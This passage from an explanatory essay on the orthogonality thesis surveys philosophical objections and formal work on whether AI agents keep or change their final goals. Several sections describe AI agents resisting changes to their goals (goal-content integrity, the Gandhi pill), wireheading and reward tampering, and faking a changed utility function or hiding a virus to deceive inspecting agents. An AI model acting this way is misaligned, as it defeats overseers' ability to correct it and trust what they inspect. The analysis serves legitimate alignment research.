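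Armstrong noted that some goals are too large for an agent to store or check. Christiano noticed that an agent can sometimes get round the storage problem with an indirect goal, such as "I want whatever is written in the envelope over there". But the agent then needs time to look up what the goal refers to, and storing the indirect goal may take more space than storing a very simple one.

Armstrong also excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence. In his Gödel example, the agent wants to prove a statement that a more intelligent version of itself could not prove. On a natural reading, this goal changes whenever the agent becomes more intelligent, because "a more intelligent version of itself" then refers to a still more capable being.

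*self reference breaks the orthogonality thesis*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this exception covers far more than Armstrong realised. A powerful machine that wants to change the physical world is part of that world, so its model of the world must include itself. According to the post, such a machine will corrupt its own model unless its final goal includes keeping the model intact. Commenters replied that a machine that wants real paperclips already has a reason to keep its model intact, since plans based on a false model would produce fewer paperclips. This reply seems right, because the agent's final goal is still only about paperclips even if it has to think about itself to make them. Being part of the world may make a goal harder to keep, but that is a question of the goal's stability.

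Yudkowsky excludes goals that dictate both what the agent brings about and how it reasons. He gives the example of making paperclips "for some terminal reason other than valuing paperclips". A clearer example is winning at chess without ever thinking more than one move ahead. An agent with this goal couldn't use much intelligence on the game without violating the goal.

In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014), the physicist Max Tegmark raises a different worry, that an AI may discover its goal refers to nothing. He imagines an AI whose goal is to maximize the number of people whose souls go to heaven. It encourages compassion and church attendance until it reaches a complete scientific understanding of human beings and discovers that there are no souls. Tegmark suspects that "maximize the meaningfulness of human life" could have the same problem. Strictly speaking, he argues, a well-defined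 goal would specify how every particle in the universe should be arranged at the end of time, and physics may not define an end of time. He concludes that the only goals we can now program that are sure to stay well defined are those expressed only in physical quantities, such as energy or entropy.

This standard is very strict. People pursue friendship and justice without being able to define them in terms of particles, and an AI might manage with similarly rough concepts. "Paperclip" is also a rough concept, and Geraschenko asked whether a paperclip maximizer might interpret the word more loosely after learning that static electricity can hold paper together. But a designer could specify steel wire of a certain shape and size, which would be close enough to a physical description for most purposes. Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*,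 examined Tegmark's challenge along with three others and judged the resulting criticisms "far from conclusive".

### The dangerous goals remain

None of these exceptions rules out the paperclip maximizer. Its goal is consistent, tractable and short, and does not mention intelligence or require a particular way of thinking. The same is true of many other goals that would leave no room for people, such as covering the Earth with solar panels.

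Some of the exceptions are more likely to rule out goals we would want an AI to have. Human values are complicated and hard to define, so limits on a goal's size or definition would affect them before they affected a goal like making paperclips. Christiano told Yudkowsky that if orthogonality failed, human values seemed much more likely to be ruled out than paperclips, and that most plausible failures would be bad news. Tegmark similarly knows of no physically definable goal that would guarantee humanity's survival, and he expects that a superintelligence with a physically definable goal could usually achieve more of it by getting rid of us. One goal on his list, maximizing the share of matter that takes the form of human beings, would presumably keep some of us alive, but not in a world we would be likely to choose.

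### Minds that believe 2 + 2 = 5

An argument that highly intelligent agents could have strange goals should not also prove that they could have equally strange beliefs. Yudkowsky suggests testing for this by replacing "wants paperclips" with "believes that 2 + 2 = 5" and checking whether the argument seems just as good. The argument from the huge number of possible minds fails this test, as he concedes. Geraschenko compared it to claiming that some integer must have two different prime factorizations because there are so many integers, when in fact none does.

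One version of the argument from Hume also fails, because it doesn't show that a mind with unusual goals could be highly intelligent. It says that something causes a mind to rank curing cancer above making paperclips, so a mind with different causes could rank them the other way round. Something also causes a mind to judge that 2 + 2 = 4, so by the same reasoning a mind could judge otherwise, but this doesn't show that such a mind could be highly intelligent either.

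The argument from paid planners applies to goals but not to false beliefs such as 2 + 2 = 5. An agent with that belief would put two boxes of paperclips beside two others, expect five boxes, and find four. Its programmers could add a rule to stop the belief from affecting stocktaking, but numbers come up everywhere, so they would need more rules for areas such as engineering and accounting. If the rules covered every use of the belief, it would be hard to say in what sense the agent still held it. Wanting paperclips doesn't lead to false predictions, so it needs no such rules. The argument from designs like AIXI also applies only to goals. These designs let the designer choose the reward, but nobody has described an otherwise effective agent whose designer can choose what it believes 2 + 2 equals.

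Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, makes a similar point about the belief that the moon is made of green cheese. A more intelligent agent is less likely to reach this conclusion, because intelligence includes the ability to avoid false beliefs. He then considers a superintelligence whose only goal is to win at Go. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", keeping a promise is no better than breaking it when both lead to the same number of wins. Because the machine is intelligent, it would reject the claim that keeping the promise is better. This depends on "better" having that meaning, and Häggström grants that his reasoning fails if there are moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent would both discover and obey.

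### What it costs to have a goal

Designs that assume unlimited computing power don't show that an agent could pursue any goal efficiently. Yudkowsky cites work on agents that can reason about and preserve their own goals. By early 2017, this work had produced designs whose computing time was roughly doubly exponential in the size of the statements they considered. If the time were 2^(2^n) steps, statements of size 5 would take about four billion steps, and statements of size 10 more than 10^308. All of these designs can be given any utility function. Anyone who thinks that all AIs will end up valuing sapient life must therefore explain why researchers could make such designs efficient for that goal but not for making paperclips.

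This is a good reply to someone who expects every AI to be benevolent, but a weaker one to Christiano, who suggests other ways efficiency might depend on the goal. Perhaps some useful algorithms naturally optimize sensory signals, and an agent must spend a constant fraction of its resources redirecting those algorithms to goals in the outside world. Or perhaps an agent's goal has to shape its behaviour at a fairly detailed level, which would take more work for a complex goal than for a simple one. He argues that if an agent used only 0.0000001% of its storage and internal communication for its goal, the goal could guide its behaviour only on a large scale.

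A constant 3% loss of efficiency would refute the orthogonality thesis by Christiano's standard, which allows no lasting gap in efficiency, but not by Yudkowsky's standard of 95% efficiency. Christiano estimated how much a 5% handicap would matter in a race between two projects to take over the world. He assumed that the more productive project wins and that productivity varies randomly, typically by a factor of two either way. A project with a 5% handicap then wins about 48% of the time. On the same assumptions, a project at 50% efficiency wins about 24% of the time, and one at 10% efficiency only about 1%. Christiano added that the handicap would matter more with more competitors, or if luck averaged out over time.

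He called a 5% loss "regrettable but far from catastrophic". He was more worried that people would sloppily estimate one approach to be 10% as effective as another when the true figure was 0.0001%. At that level the handicapped project has practically no chance of winning, although its design still counts as a possible agent.

In *Orthogonality is expensive*, Beren Millidge describes a more familiar limit, the amount of computation an AI needs to switch goals freely. He distinguishes orthogonality in design, meaning that we can build an AI to optimize for any goal, from orthogonality at runtime, meaning that a finished AI can switch between arbitrary goals while operating. To switch freely, an AI needs a separate world model, planner and reward function, so that someone can replace the reward function without changing the rest. Planning everything afresh at each step takes an enormous amount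 of computation. Many machine-learning systems therefore learn directly which actions earn reward, much as a courier might memorize one route instead of consulting a map. This takes less computation, but what a system learns for one reward may be useless for another, and its model of the world may leave out everything irrelevant to the original reward.

Commenters on Millidge's essay pointed out that the orthogonality thesis is about which systems can be designed. A system's inability to switch from chess to paperclips is no evidence that its designers couldn't have trained a system for paperclips from the start. Nor does a paperclip maximizer need the absolute separation between intelligence and values that *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* finds unrealistic. Its knowledge, habits of reasoning and desire for paperclips could be thoroughly entangled. Such a system might be poorly suited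 to any other goal and still be very good at making paperclips.

We should expect more agents that take fewer resources to build and run, because developers prefer such designs and inefficient agents may lose to efficient ones. But a burden that is the same for every goal doesn't make any goal rarer than another. If switching goals takes the same resources for a benevolent AI and a paperclip maximizer, we have no reason on those grounds to expect more of one than the other. To show that some goals will be rarer, a critic has to show that they require more resources than others. For example, if Christiano's suspicion about sensory signals is correct, agents that care only about their own reward would require fewer resources than agents that care about anything in the outside world, whether people or paperclips.

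## The objection that an intelligent agent would reject a pointless goal

A superintelligent paperclip maximizer would presumably have mastered moral philosophy, if only to deceive people better. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson accepts that it might never use this learning to question its goal, but he denies that this is trivial. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2023) quotes him in support of the objection. Armstrong found the underlying view, that any sufficiently intelligent being would behave morally, "surprisingly common".

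Someone who raises this objection could be making any of the three claims. The possibility version is that nobody can fully understand morality without caring about it, so a fully intelligent paperclip maximizer cannot exist. The stability version is that such machines could exist, but most would drop the goal after thinking about it. The prevalence version is that the abilities a machine needs for high intelligence usually come with better goals, so few highly intelligent machines would care only about paperclips.

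### Does moral knowledge motivate?

The possibility version needs four premises:

- There are objective moral truths, and they condemn turning the world into paperclips.
- Every agent above some level of intelligence knows these truths.
- Any agent that sincerely judges that it ought to do something has some motivation to do it.
- This motivation always outweighs the agent's other motives.

The first premise combines moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths, with a claim about what they are. The third premise is moral internalism. Externalists reject it because they think a person could sincerely judge that stealing is wrong and still feel no reluctance to steal. Häggström is sceptical of a set of premises much like this one, which he calls the "Moral Realism Tall Order".

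Dung cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers. Among specialists in metaethics (the study of what morality is and whether we can know it), about 65% accepted or leaned towards realism, and about 41% did so for internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the real share is probably lower.

Many internalists would also reject the fourth premise, because they think other motives can outweigh moral ones. Some claim only that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a paperclip maximizer may be neither.

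Dung argues that even the strong form of internalism would not protect us. If a machine wrote excellent ethics papers, told people that killing is wrong, and then turned them all into paperclips, a strong internalist would say that it never sincerely judged killing to be wrong. Perhaps by "wrong" it meant only "what people call wrong". Internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, so it affects how we describe this machine but not whether anyone could build it.

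The objector could insist that a machine without sincere moral judgements is not *fully* intelligent. But then the objector's claim about what is possible is true only by definition, and the machine can still predict and plan as well as before. To make a claim about intelligence in Bostrom's sense, the objector would have to show that a machine without such judgements must plan badly.

A machine can predict what people will do if it knows what they *believe* is right. An atheist historian, for example, can work out what a medieval monk would eat on a fast day without feeling any obligation to fast. This answers one defence of the objection, which is that a machine could hardly take over the world without anticipating human resistance, and so would have to learn any moral truths people respond to.

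### Bostrom's answers if Hume was wrong

Hume distinguished facts from what we ought to do, and he also argued that beliefs alone never motivate anyone to act. Believing that it is raining makes you take an umbrella only if you want to stay dry. If he was right, learning a moral truth would not by itself give a machine a new motive.

Bostrom welcomes this support but does not rely on it. He gives three ways the orthogonality thesis could be true even if some beliefs motivate by themselves, and any one of them would be enough.

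An agent might have standing desires strong enough to override whatever its beliefs motivate it to do. On Philosophical Disquisitions, Danaher describes the goals Bostrom needs here as overwhelming and dynamically stable. He expects a staunch realist to answer that moral beliefs would override any final goal the agent is supposed to have. Neither side can win by stipulating which motive is stronger. But Bostrom needs less than Danaher's description suggests. To refute the claim that such an agent cannot exist, he needs the desire for paperclips to be overwhelming only for a time. Its stability matters only if the critic says that the machine would later abandon the goal.

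Bentham's Bulldog has two objections to the idea of an overriding desire. The first is that developers train AI systems and cannot simply write in the goals they want. The second is that people do overcome strong instincts, such as disgust, by thinking about them. These objections give reason to doubt that an overriding desire for paperclips would be common or permanent, but they don't show that no machine could have one.

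Bostrom next suggests that an agent may be highly intelligent without acquiring the motivating beliefs. Danaher compares this to the philosopher Alvin Plantinga's argument that natural selection favors whatever helps genes survive, which might include some false beliefs. An AI might similarly get what it wants without true beliefs about morality. Danaher adds that developers would presumably try to build machines that acquire true beliefs, but Bostrom claims only that intelligence doesn't guarantee them in every domain.

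Bentham's Bulldog thinks such ignorance would be bizarre. A machine capable of taking over the world would know calculus and that no bachelor can be married. If it can discover these truths, which are not about physical objects, the argument goes, it should be able to discover moral truths too. A commenter on the post replied that false moral views, unlike false views about what is possible, do not seem incoherent. Mistakes in calculus will also make the machine's factories fail, whereas a mistake about the value of paperclips will not reduce the number it makes. The need to plan well therefore gives the machine a reason to correct its mathematics, but no similar reason to correct its morals.

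Finally, Bostrom suggests that a highly intelligent system might be so alien that nothing in it corresponds to beliefs or desires. Danaher finds this hard to imagine, partly because it is unclear what would count as corresponding. Even AIXI has probabilities and rewards, which resemble beliefs and desires. This is the least useful of Bostrom's suggestions, but the orthogonality thesis doesn't depend on it.

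### The man who ignores Tuesdays

The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the normal way, except that he never cares about those on a future Tuesday. On Monday he would choose agony the next day over a pinprick on Wednesday. When Tuesday comes, he minds the agony as much as anyone would.

Parfit considers this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but says the man could still be intelligent. The man may even need to plan unusually well, because he will probably want to cancel the agony on Tuesday morning and so has to make arrangements on Monday that are hard to undo.

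Bentham's Bulldog draws the opposite conclusion from the case, arguing that a fully rational man would realise that the day of the week makes no difference to how bad a pain is. Likewise, a machine vastly more intelligent than the mathematician John von Neumann would realise that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not.

The same commenter distinguished procedural rationality, which includes weighing evidence and avoiding contradictions, from substantive rationality, which means responding correctly to what matters. Procedural rationality is close to intelligence, and substantive rationality is close to wisdom. Bentham's Bulldog answered that reasoning can reveal new truths as well as make our existing beliefs consistent.

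Parfit's example cannot settle that disagreement. It is a good counterexample to the claim that irrational preferences and skilful planning never go together, but it leaves open whether the man would keep his preference if he became much more intelligent and thought about it for a century.

### Would reflection change the goal?

The stability version assumes that most highly intelligent paperclip maximizers would examine their final goal, judge it pointless, and care more about this judgement than about paperclips. To refute this, one would have to show that at least half of them, not just one, would either never examine the goal or keep it after examining it.

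In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that the case for existential risk from AI uses the word "intelligence" in two senses. They reconstruct the case from two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is the orthogonality thesis. They think the first premise concerns general intelligence, meaning roughly the human kind but more of it, while the second concerns instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given goal. They accept each premise on its own reading, but argue that the conclusion doesn't follow if the word changes its meaning between them.

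General intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, but this doesn't answer the objection, because instrumental intelligence might be compatible with any goal while general intelligence is not. Similarly, someone can be excellent at chess without knowing any French, but nobody can be excellent at every school subject without it. Müller and Cannon suggest that general intelligence also includes the ability to reflect on one's goals, since humans reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the new ones.

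Müller and Cannon then consider using instrumental intelligence in both premises. A chess program is no threat, because it deals only with the board. To become dangerous, it would have to take account of other things that affect whether it wins, such as its power supply and its opponents' psychology. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for ways to carry out an order, with a general, who keeps reconsidering what the problem is and may sacrifice a battle to win the war. They imagine an improved Go program, AlphaGo+++, with the general's breadth of view. As they understand the argument for existential risk, this program could conclude that killing all humans would improve its chances of winning, but not that some things are more important than winning at Go. They find this distinction arbitrary.

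Their general is a poor example for their purpose. She gives up a battle because she still wants to win the war, so she changes an instrumental goal and keeps her final one. A machine could be just as flexible about its instrumental goals without ever changing its final goal of making paperclips.

Häggström replies that the argument for risk needs only instrumental intelligence. He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal, since otherwise it would lack an ability that humans have. How often it would do so is an open question and may depend on its design. But a superintelligence whose goal is to make paperclips would need a standard to compare that goal with another, such as preserving ecosystems. The standard it already has is the number of paperclips, and switching goals would usually be a mistake by that standard.

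He also finds the complaint about AlphaGo+++ ambiguous. Calling a thought "accessible" to a machine could mean that the machine can consider whether the thought is true, or that it can conclude that the thought is true. A superintelligence could consider any moral claim that we can. If "wrong" meant "against the Ten Commandments", it could also conclude that killing everyone is wrong. But a machine that cared only about Go would have no reason to care about the Ten Commandments unless something like the Tall Order were true.

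The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the machine could not rise above its narrow concern with paperclips. Häggström answered that such a machine would never really have had the goal of making paperclips, only the goal of making them until it found something worthier. This answer is too easy, because one could redescribe any machine that dropped its goal in the same way, and then nothing would count as evidence for the stability claim. The answer works only if we can identify the final goal independently, for instance by finding a clause about worthier goals in the machine's code. Häggström later admits that his answer has "a bit of circularity", since it assumes that stable final goals of this kind are possible.

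Müller and Cannon discuss two ways to repair the argument for risk. The first is to claim that no goal is better than any other, so an agent could not discover a better one by reflecting. They object that people who warn about AI have neither stated nor defended this assumption. The second is to claim that a machine could have moral insight without moral motivation. They doubt that this is possible, and also ask whether a superintelligence "without motivation" would be dangerous. But a machine without *moral* motivation can still be highly motivated to do something else, as a paperclip maximizer is to make paperclips.

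Dung defends this second repair by arguing that an agent can be able to reconsider a goal without having a motive to change it, and that a machine that wants only paperclips normally has none. He then asks why humans do revise their final goals. One possible answer is that they don't, if our real final goals are basic drives such as those for food and oxygen. This seems doubtful, since people have starved themselves to death for a cause. Dung's other answer is that humans and AI systems are very different, so what happens to human goals may be a poor guide to what happens to an AI's.

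Critics therefore need to explain why a machine would care what it concludes on reflection. Bentham's Bulldog argues that even someone with an overpowering urge to make paperclips would see, on first feeling pleasure, that pleasure is more worth bringing about than paperclips. A superintelligence might already be conscious, or might try to become conscious to find out what it was missing. On this view, it would then realise that the distinction between its own pleasure and everyone else's is arbitrary.

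This is the strongest form of the objection, because the machine discovers the value of pleasure directly. It still works only if the machine is conscious, pleasure is objectively good, and noticing this changes what the machine wants. A machine without consciousness would also need a reason to become conscious, and curiosity about what is good is not a reason for a machine that cares only about paperclips.

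Häggström pictures an agent's changing goal as a path through the space of all possible goals, and asks where the path can end. The orthogonality thesis suggests that it could end almost anywhere, while the Tall Order suggests a single end point, the goal that objective morality prescribes. The comparison, which he credits to Armstrong, also allows for a limited number of end points. In that case, designers would have to start an AI's goal close enough to a good end point for it to finish there.

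A single moral end point might not be good for us. If the true morality consists only of maximizing pleasure, a superintelligence would have reason to turn all available matter into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram, which is unlikely to be human brains. Bostrom considered this possibility in *Superintelligence* and proposed a compromise in which humanity keeps the Milky Way and the superintelligence uses the other galaxies to maximize pleasure. Müller and Cannon themselves think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best. Bentham's Bulldog accepts the consequence, writing that we should be killed if it is objectively good to kill us.

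### Better abilities, better goals

The prevalence version has weaker premises. It requires that the process producing highly intelligent agents give most of them moral knowledge, and that most agents with moral knowledge have goals consistent with it. If a process often produced brilliant agents with excellent moral knowledge and terrible goals, the prevalence version would be false for that process.

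The online essay *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* defends this version, despite its title. It argues that if there are moral facts, intelligent agents will tend to learn them along with other facts, and that believing something is wrong is a strong motive not to do it. It concludes that superintelligent agents are "likely to be moral". The essay concedes that this does not refute Yudkowsky's weak thesis that some possible design pursues paperclips.

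Even if each step of an argument is likely, the chance that they all hold can be much lower. If realism has an 80% chance of being true, and each of the next two steps has an 80% chance given the ones before, the chance that all three hold is only about 51%. A commenter also pointed out that a machine might become intelligent enough to disempower humanity long before it could reliably find the moral truth.

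Bentham's Bulldog puts the chance of moral realism at 85%, then raises it to 92.5% by arguing that we should act as if realism were true, because nothing matters if it is false. That may be a reason to act as if realism were true, but it is not evidence for realism. If there are no moral truths, a superintelligence will not find any. Other realists are more cautious. *Against Coercion* (2026) gives "a decent chance" that humans and AI would agree about values if moral truths are as real as mathematical ones, because it is unclear how either would discover them.

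Some of the evidence for this version comes from humans. Peter Railton, whom Dung discusses, points to cognitive deficits in psychopaths. He suggests that learning to respond to the moral features of a situation and learning to respond to its other features depend on each other. If so, it would be hard to remove an AI's moral sensitivity without damaging its general intelligence. Dung replies, as before, that moral ability is not the same as moral motivation. This is a good reply to the claim that the two must go together, but a weaker one to Railton, who could be right that they usually do.

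Aaronson's evidence is that very few great scientists supported the Nazis, a point Dung also mentions, with Werner Heisenberg as the most striking exception. Armstrong's own list includes the mathematician Oswald Teichmüller and the physicist Philipp Lenard, both Nazis. Neither list is a proper sample. We could infer little about machines even from a strong correlation among scientists, because scientists have human brains and upbringings, and a machine need not have either.

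*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes asking a language model whether, if it were a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. The model said it would not, because the point of a cure is to save lives and end suffering. This is evidence that an AI can understand what people want from a cure for cancer. It is much weaker evidence about the model's goals because, as the paper acknowledges, a system that wanted to disempower humanity would be unlikely to announce its plans.

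### Philosophical ability

A commenter on Armstrong's 2012 draft suggested a more specific link between intelligence and goals. Suppose an agent can improve itself beyond a certain point only if it has "philosophical ability", the ability to solve confusing problems that are hard to formalize. Suppose also that this ability reliably leads agents to decide that a particular goal is the right one. Every agent that improved itself beyond that point would then have the same goal. This argument covers only agents that become intelligent by improving themselves, so it is not a possibility claim, though it sounds like one. Someone might still build a highly intelligent agent with a different goal by another route.

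Armstrong asked why anyone should find it plausible that philosophical ability would give every agent the same goal. Nobody, he said, would expect this of mathematical ability. The commenter replied that an agent improving itself has to think about decision theory, the study of how to choose given one's beliefs and goals. How to choose and what to aim for are both questions about what one ought to do. Humans reason philosophically about both, while animals and existing narrow AI systems do so about neither, which suggests that a single ability might be responsible. The commenter added that philosophers dislike arbitrariness, and an ideal philosopher might decide that every goal except seeking pleasure and avoiding pain is arbitrary.

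Another participant objected that this confuses arbitrary beliefs with arbitrary goals. An agent with arbitrary beliefs will make bad predictions and so achieve less of its goal, but a goal is no harder to achieve for being arbitrary. If the agent foresees that its decision theory will serve its goal badly in some situation, it can switch to a better one without asking whether the goal is worthwhile. The original commenter doubted that such switches would take an agent all the way to the best decision theory, and thought that an agent unable to reason philosophically might therefore remain less powerful.

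Armstrong eventually granted that this was at least an argument, and a small piece of evidence. But he replied that some decision theories being worse than others doesn't mean that one is best, and that the philosophical progress he could see was about how to achieve goals, not which goals to have. The commenter had asked only for the suggestion to count as more than "very unlikely", which seems fair, since nobody knows what philosophical ability consists of. But even if philosophical ability does lead agents to a single goal, the argument gives no reason to expect that goal to be kind.

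Evidence about AI systems could make the question less speculative. Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* raises the possibility that superintelligence will be good at philosophy by default. It also proposes that philosophers grade AI systems and that the best systems then grade their successors. If systems that became better at philosophy in this way also came to share goals that nobody had trained into them, the commenter's suggestion would be much more plausible.

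*Value convergence through rational inquiry* proposes testing a similar idea, that AI systems' goals converge when they investigate what the value terms in those goals refer to. Its example is a superintelligence built in the 1800s, which might have accepted slavery or asked whether its makers were right about it. An AI told to "do good" would have a value term in its goal to investigate. A paperclip maximizer could also study what "good" means, but its goal doesn't contain the word.

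## Whether an agent would choose to change its own goal

Häggström points out that a paperclip maximizer would judge any new goal by how many paperclips adopting it would produce, and this applies beyond moral reflection. Whenever an intelligent agent chooses its own final goal, it seems to have a reason to keep the one it has. If agents usually act on that reason, the stability claim is false for deliberate changes of goal.

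### Judging a new goal by the old one

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argues that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions from modification. He calls this a "drive", meaning a tendency that will be present unless something counteracts it. In a talk about the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he imagines a chess robot that can rewrite its own software. The robot has a strong reason to do so, because a better algorithm would help it in every future game. But a rewrite that subtly changed its goal would make every future game go worse, as judged by its current goal. The robot would therefore study its own workings closely before changing anything.

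Yudkowsky makes the argument with a thought experiment in which Gandhi, who doesn't want people to be murdered, is offered a pill that will make him want to kill. Gandhi refuses because he foresees that he would murder people if he took it. He might be very glad afterward that he had taken the pill, but he has to decide beforehand, while he still doesn't want people to be murdered.

The same reasoning applies to a paperclip maximizer that considers caring about human welfare instead. Suppose it expects to make a million paperclips if it keeps its goal and ten thousand if it switches. It keeps its goal because it compares the two options only by how many paperclips it expects to make, even though switching might do people a great deal of good.

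Bostrom calls this reason for keeping a goal "goal-content integrity". It covers only final goals, because an intelligent agent will routinely change its instrumental goals as it learns more. He considers it, in a sense, more fundamental than survival. A program that can copy itself or move between machines need not care about preserving any particular copy, so a paperclip maximizer could accept deletion if its replacement would make more paperclips.

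The argument applies whether or not the goal is good, so it covers Gandhi's goal as well as the machine's. It does require the goal to concern the future. An agent that wants only the paperclips it can make before midnight has no reason to care what it will want tomorrow. The conclusion also describes only the normal case, as the title of Arbital's *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default* indicates.

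### Three ways of valuing the future

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized the argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and found that it works for only one of three kinds of agent. In their model, one part of each action affects the world, and the other selects the utility function the agent will use at the next step, or its whole policy (its rule for choosing actions). The agent can make any such change at any time. It scores each step between 0 and 1 and discounts the future by multiplying a score k steps ahead by γ^k, where γ is a number between 0 and 1.

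The three kinds of agent differ in how they value what comes after a change:

- A **hedonistic** agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then.
- An **ignorant** agent scores the future with its present utility function, but assumes that its present policy will go on choosing its actions whatever it does to itself.
- A **realistic** agent also uses its present utility function, but predicts what its modified self would actually do.

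Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface and discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that gives every situation a score of 1. Suppose γ is 0.9, and the agent scores an average of 0.6 per step while it is trying to win but would score 0.1 by its original utility function once it had stopped trying.

| Agent | Value of keeping its goal | Value of switching |
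|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 |

The hedonistic agent expects a score of 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10. The ignorant agent thinks it will play just as well after the switch. The realistic agent expects one more good move, worth 0.6, followed by careless play worth 0.1 a step, which adds only 0.9 after discounting.

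Everitt and colleagues proved that these patterns are general. For a hedonistic agent, giving itself a perfect score is always an optimal choice, whatever its original goal. At worst, it would then care only about surviving to keep that score. An ignorant agent is indifferent to rewriting itself, so it might damage itself by accident. A realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy will adopt only policies that serve its original utility function equally well. It may make its code faster, but it won't replace its goal. Hibbard had proved that at least one optimal policy does not modify itself, and the new theorem covers all optimal policies.

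Everitt and colleagues admit that the realistic agent's good performance is "nearly tautological", because the agent is defined to value the future by its original utility function. Their more informative result is that two other agent designs, both easy to choose by mistake, do not preserve the goal.

The theorem also assumes that the agent chooses perfectly and knows what each modification would do. Its utility function must give no positive or negative value to self-modification itself. Finally, what the agent observes must not depend on how it has modified itself, which rules out other agents who inspect its code and treat it differently based on what they find.

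Even with all these assumptions, the agent might not do what its designers wanted. The chess agent's original utility function is the reward it receives from the chess program. A realistic agent would refuse to replace that function, but the theorem does not rule out its tampering with the program to get higher rewards. This is the delusion box problem again, and it can occur even when the agent keeps its goal perfectly.

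### Bostrom's four exceptions

Bostrom lists four factors that could lead an agent to intentionally change its final goal. Everitt and colleagues' model leaves out all four.

*Social signalling* matters when others can see an agent's goals and use them to predict its behaviour. An agent might miss a profitable deal because nobody trusts it to do its part. It could then make keeping its commitments a final goal and let others verify the change.

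*Social preferences* are other people's wishes about what the agent should want. If a government switched off every AI that did not value human life, a paperclip maximizer might do better by coming to value it. Bostrom notes that an agent could also change its goal to frustrate such wishes.

An agent's *preferences about its own goals* can directly require it to change them. Bostrom's example is an agent whose final goal is to become an agent motivated by compassion. Omohundro gives a stranger example, in which an agent's utility is the total time for which its stored utility function has the value zero, so the best thing it can do is overwrite that function. The mind that wants to be stupid is a similar case, though it gives up its intelligence rather than its goal.

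The last factor is *storage costs*. Suppose part of a paperclip maximizer's utility function takes up memory that the agent could use to make ten more paperclips. If that part has a one-in-a-million chance of ever affecting a decision, and the decision would be worth a thousand paperclips, keeping it is worth only 0.001 of a paperclip on average, so the agent should delete it and use the memory to make the ten.

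In all four cases the agent still judges the change by its present goal, and finds that the change serves that goal. The exceptions are therefore consistent with the reasoning behind Gandhi's refusal, and show that this reasoning can sometimes support adopting a new goal.

Humans seem to be a more serious problem for the argument. Someone who doesn't particularly like children now may still decide to have a child, expecting to love the child for its own sake later. Bostrom suggests that such a person may already value becoming someone who cares in this way, or may value the experience of being a parent, which brings the new goal with it. He adds that people often don't know precisely what their final goals are. These explanations are plausible but hard to test, because one can nearly always credit a person with some earlier goal that the change served.

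### A promise that pays

Of the four factors, signalling probably has the widest application, since most agents share the world with others. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, build their case mainly on it. ("AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI with broad rather than specialized abilities.) They give three conditions that probably cover most cases in which an AGI would want to change its utility function:

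- It expects to do better, by its old utility function, if it makes the change.
- It cares how other agents will treat it.
- Other agents can at least partly observe its utility function.

The first condition can be met, though it looks contradictory, because changing the goal may be part of the behaviour that best serves the old goal. Otherwise, the agent could adopt that behaviour and keep its goal. Miller and colleagues imagine a villain with a gun and a brain scanner who will destroy everything you value unless the scanner shows that your values have changed. Changing only your behaviour won't help, because the villain checks your values directly.

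This can happen even when no one is malicious. Suppose an AI gains 10 if Alice cooperates, and it promises to reward her in return. Once she has cooperated, giving her the reward would only reduce the AI's payoff from 10 to 7, so it won't do it. Alice foresees this and refuses to cooperate, and the AI gets 0.

Now suppose the AI first rewrites its utility function so that breaking a promise subtracts 5, and lets Alice inspect the code. If she cooperates, breaking the promise would be worth 10 − 5 = 5 to the AI and keeping it would be worth 7, so the AI will pay. Alice can see this, so she cooperates. The AI ends up with 7 instead of 0 as measured by its old utility function, which had no penalty for breaking promises. Any penalty greater than 3 would have worked.

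Faking the change convincingly would be even better for the AI, which would get the 10 without giving anything up. If Alice detects a fake with probability d and then refuses to cooperate, faking is worth 10(1 − d) on average, which is less than 7 when d is more than 30%. Whether the AI really changes its goal may therefore depend on how well others can read its code. Miller and colleagues expect other agents to look for evidence that is hard to fake. They also describe an AGI that really does change its goal but hides a virus that will later restore the old one. After the change, the AGI would not want its old goal back and would have to spend resources searching for the virus.

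The AI might not need to change its goal if it kept its promises to protect its reputation. Miller and colleagues doubt that this would always be enough, since a single betrayal is sometimes very profitable. The AI also wouldn't want to make itself honest about everything. In another of their examples, it defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker will leave a strong castle alone, destroy a weak one, and raid only the fields if unsure. An AI that cannot lie will announce that the castle is strong whenever it is, so the attacker can infer from its silence that the castle is weak. If the AI loses 10 when the castle is destroyed and 2 when the fields are raided, an honest AI loses 5 on average, while an AI that everyone knows to be a liar loses only 2.

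These changes of goal are rational, but they are very different from what people expect when they say a superintelligence would outgrow paperclips. The AI in the promise game still wants paperclips, or whatever its payoff measures, and has added a second final goal because having that goal helps it achieve the first. This AI counts as having lost its goal if the stability claim is about agents that care *only* about paperclips, but not if the claim is about agents that care about paperclips at all.

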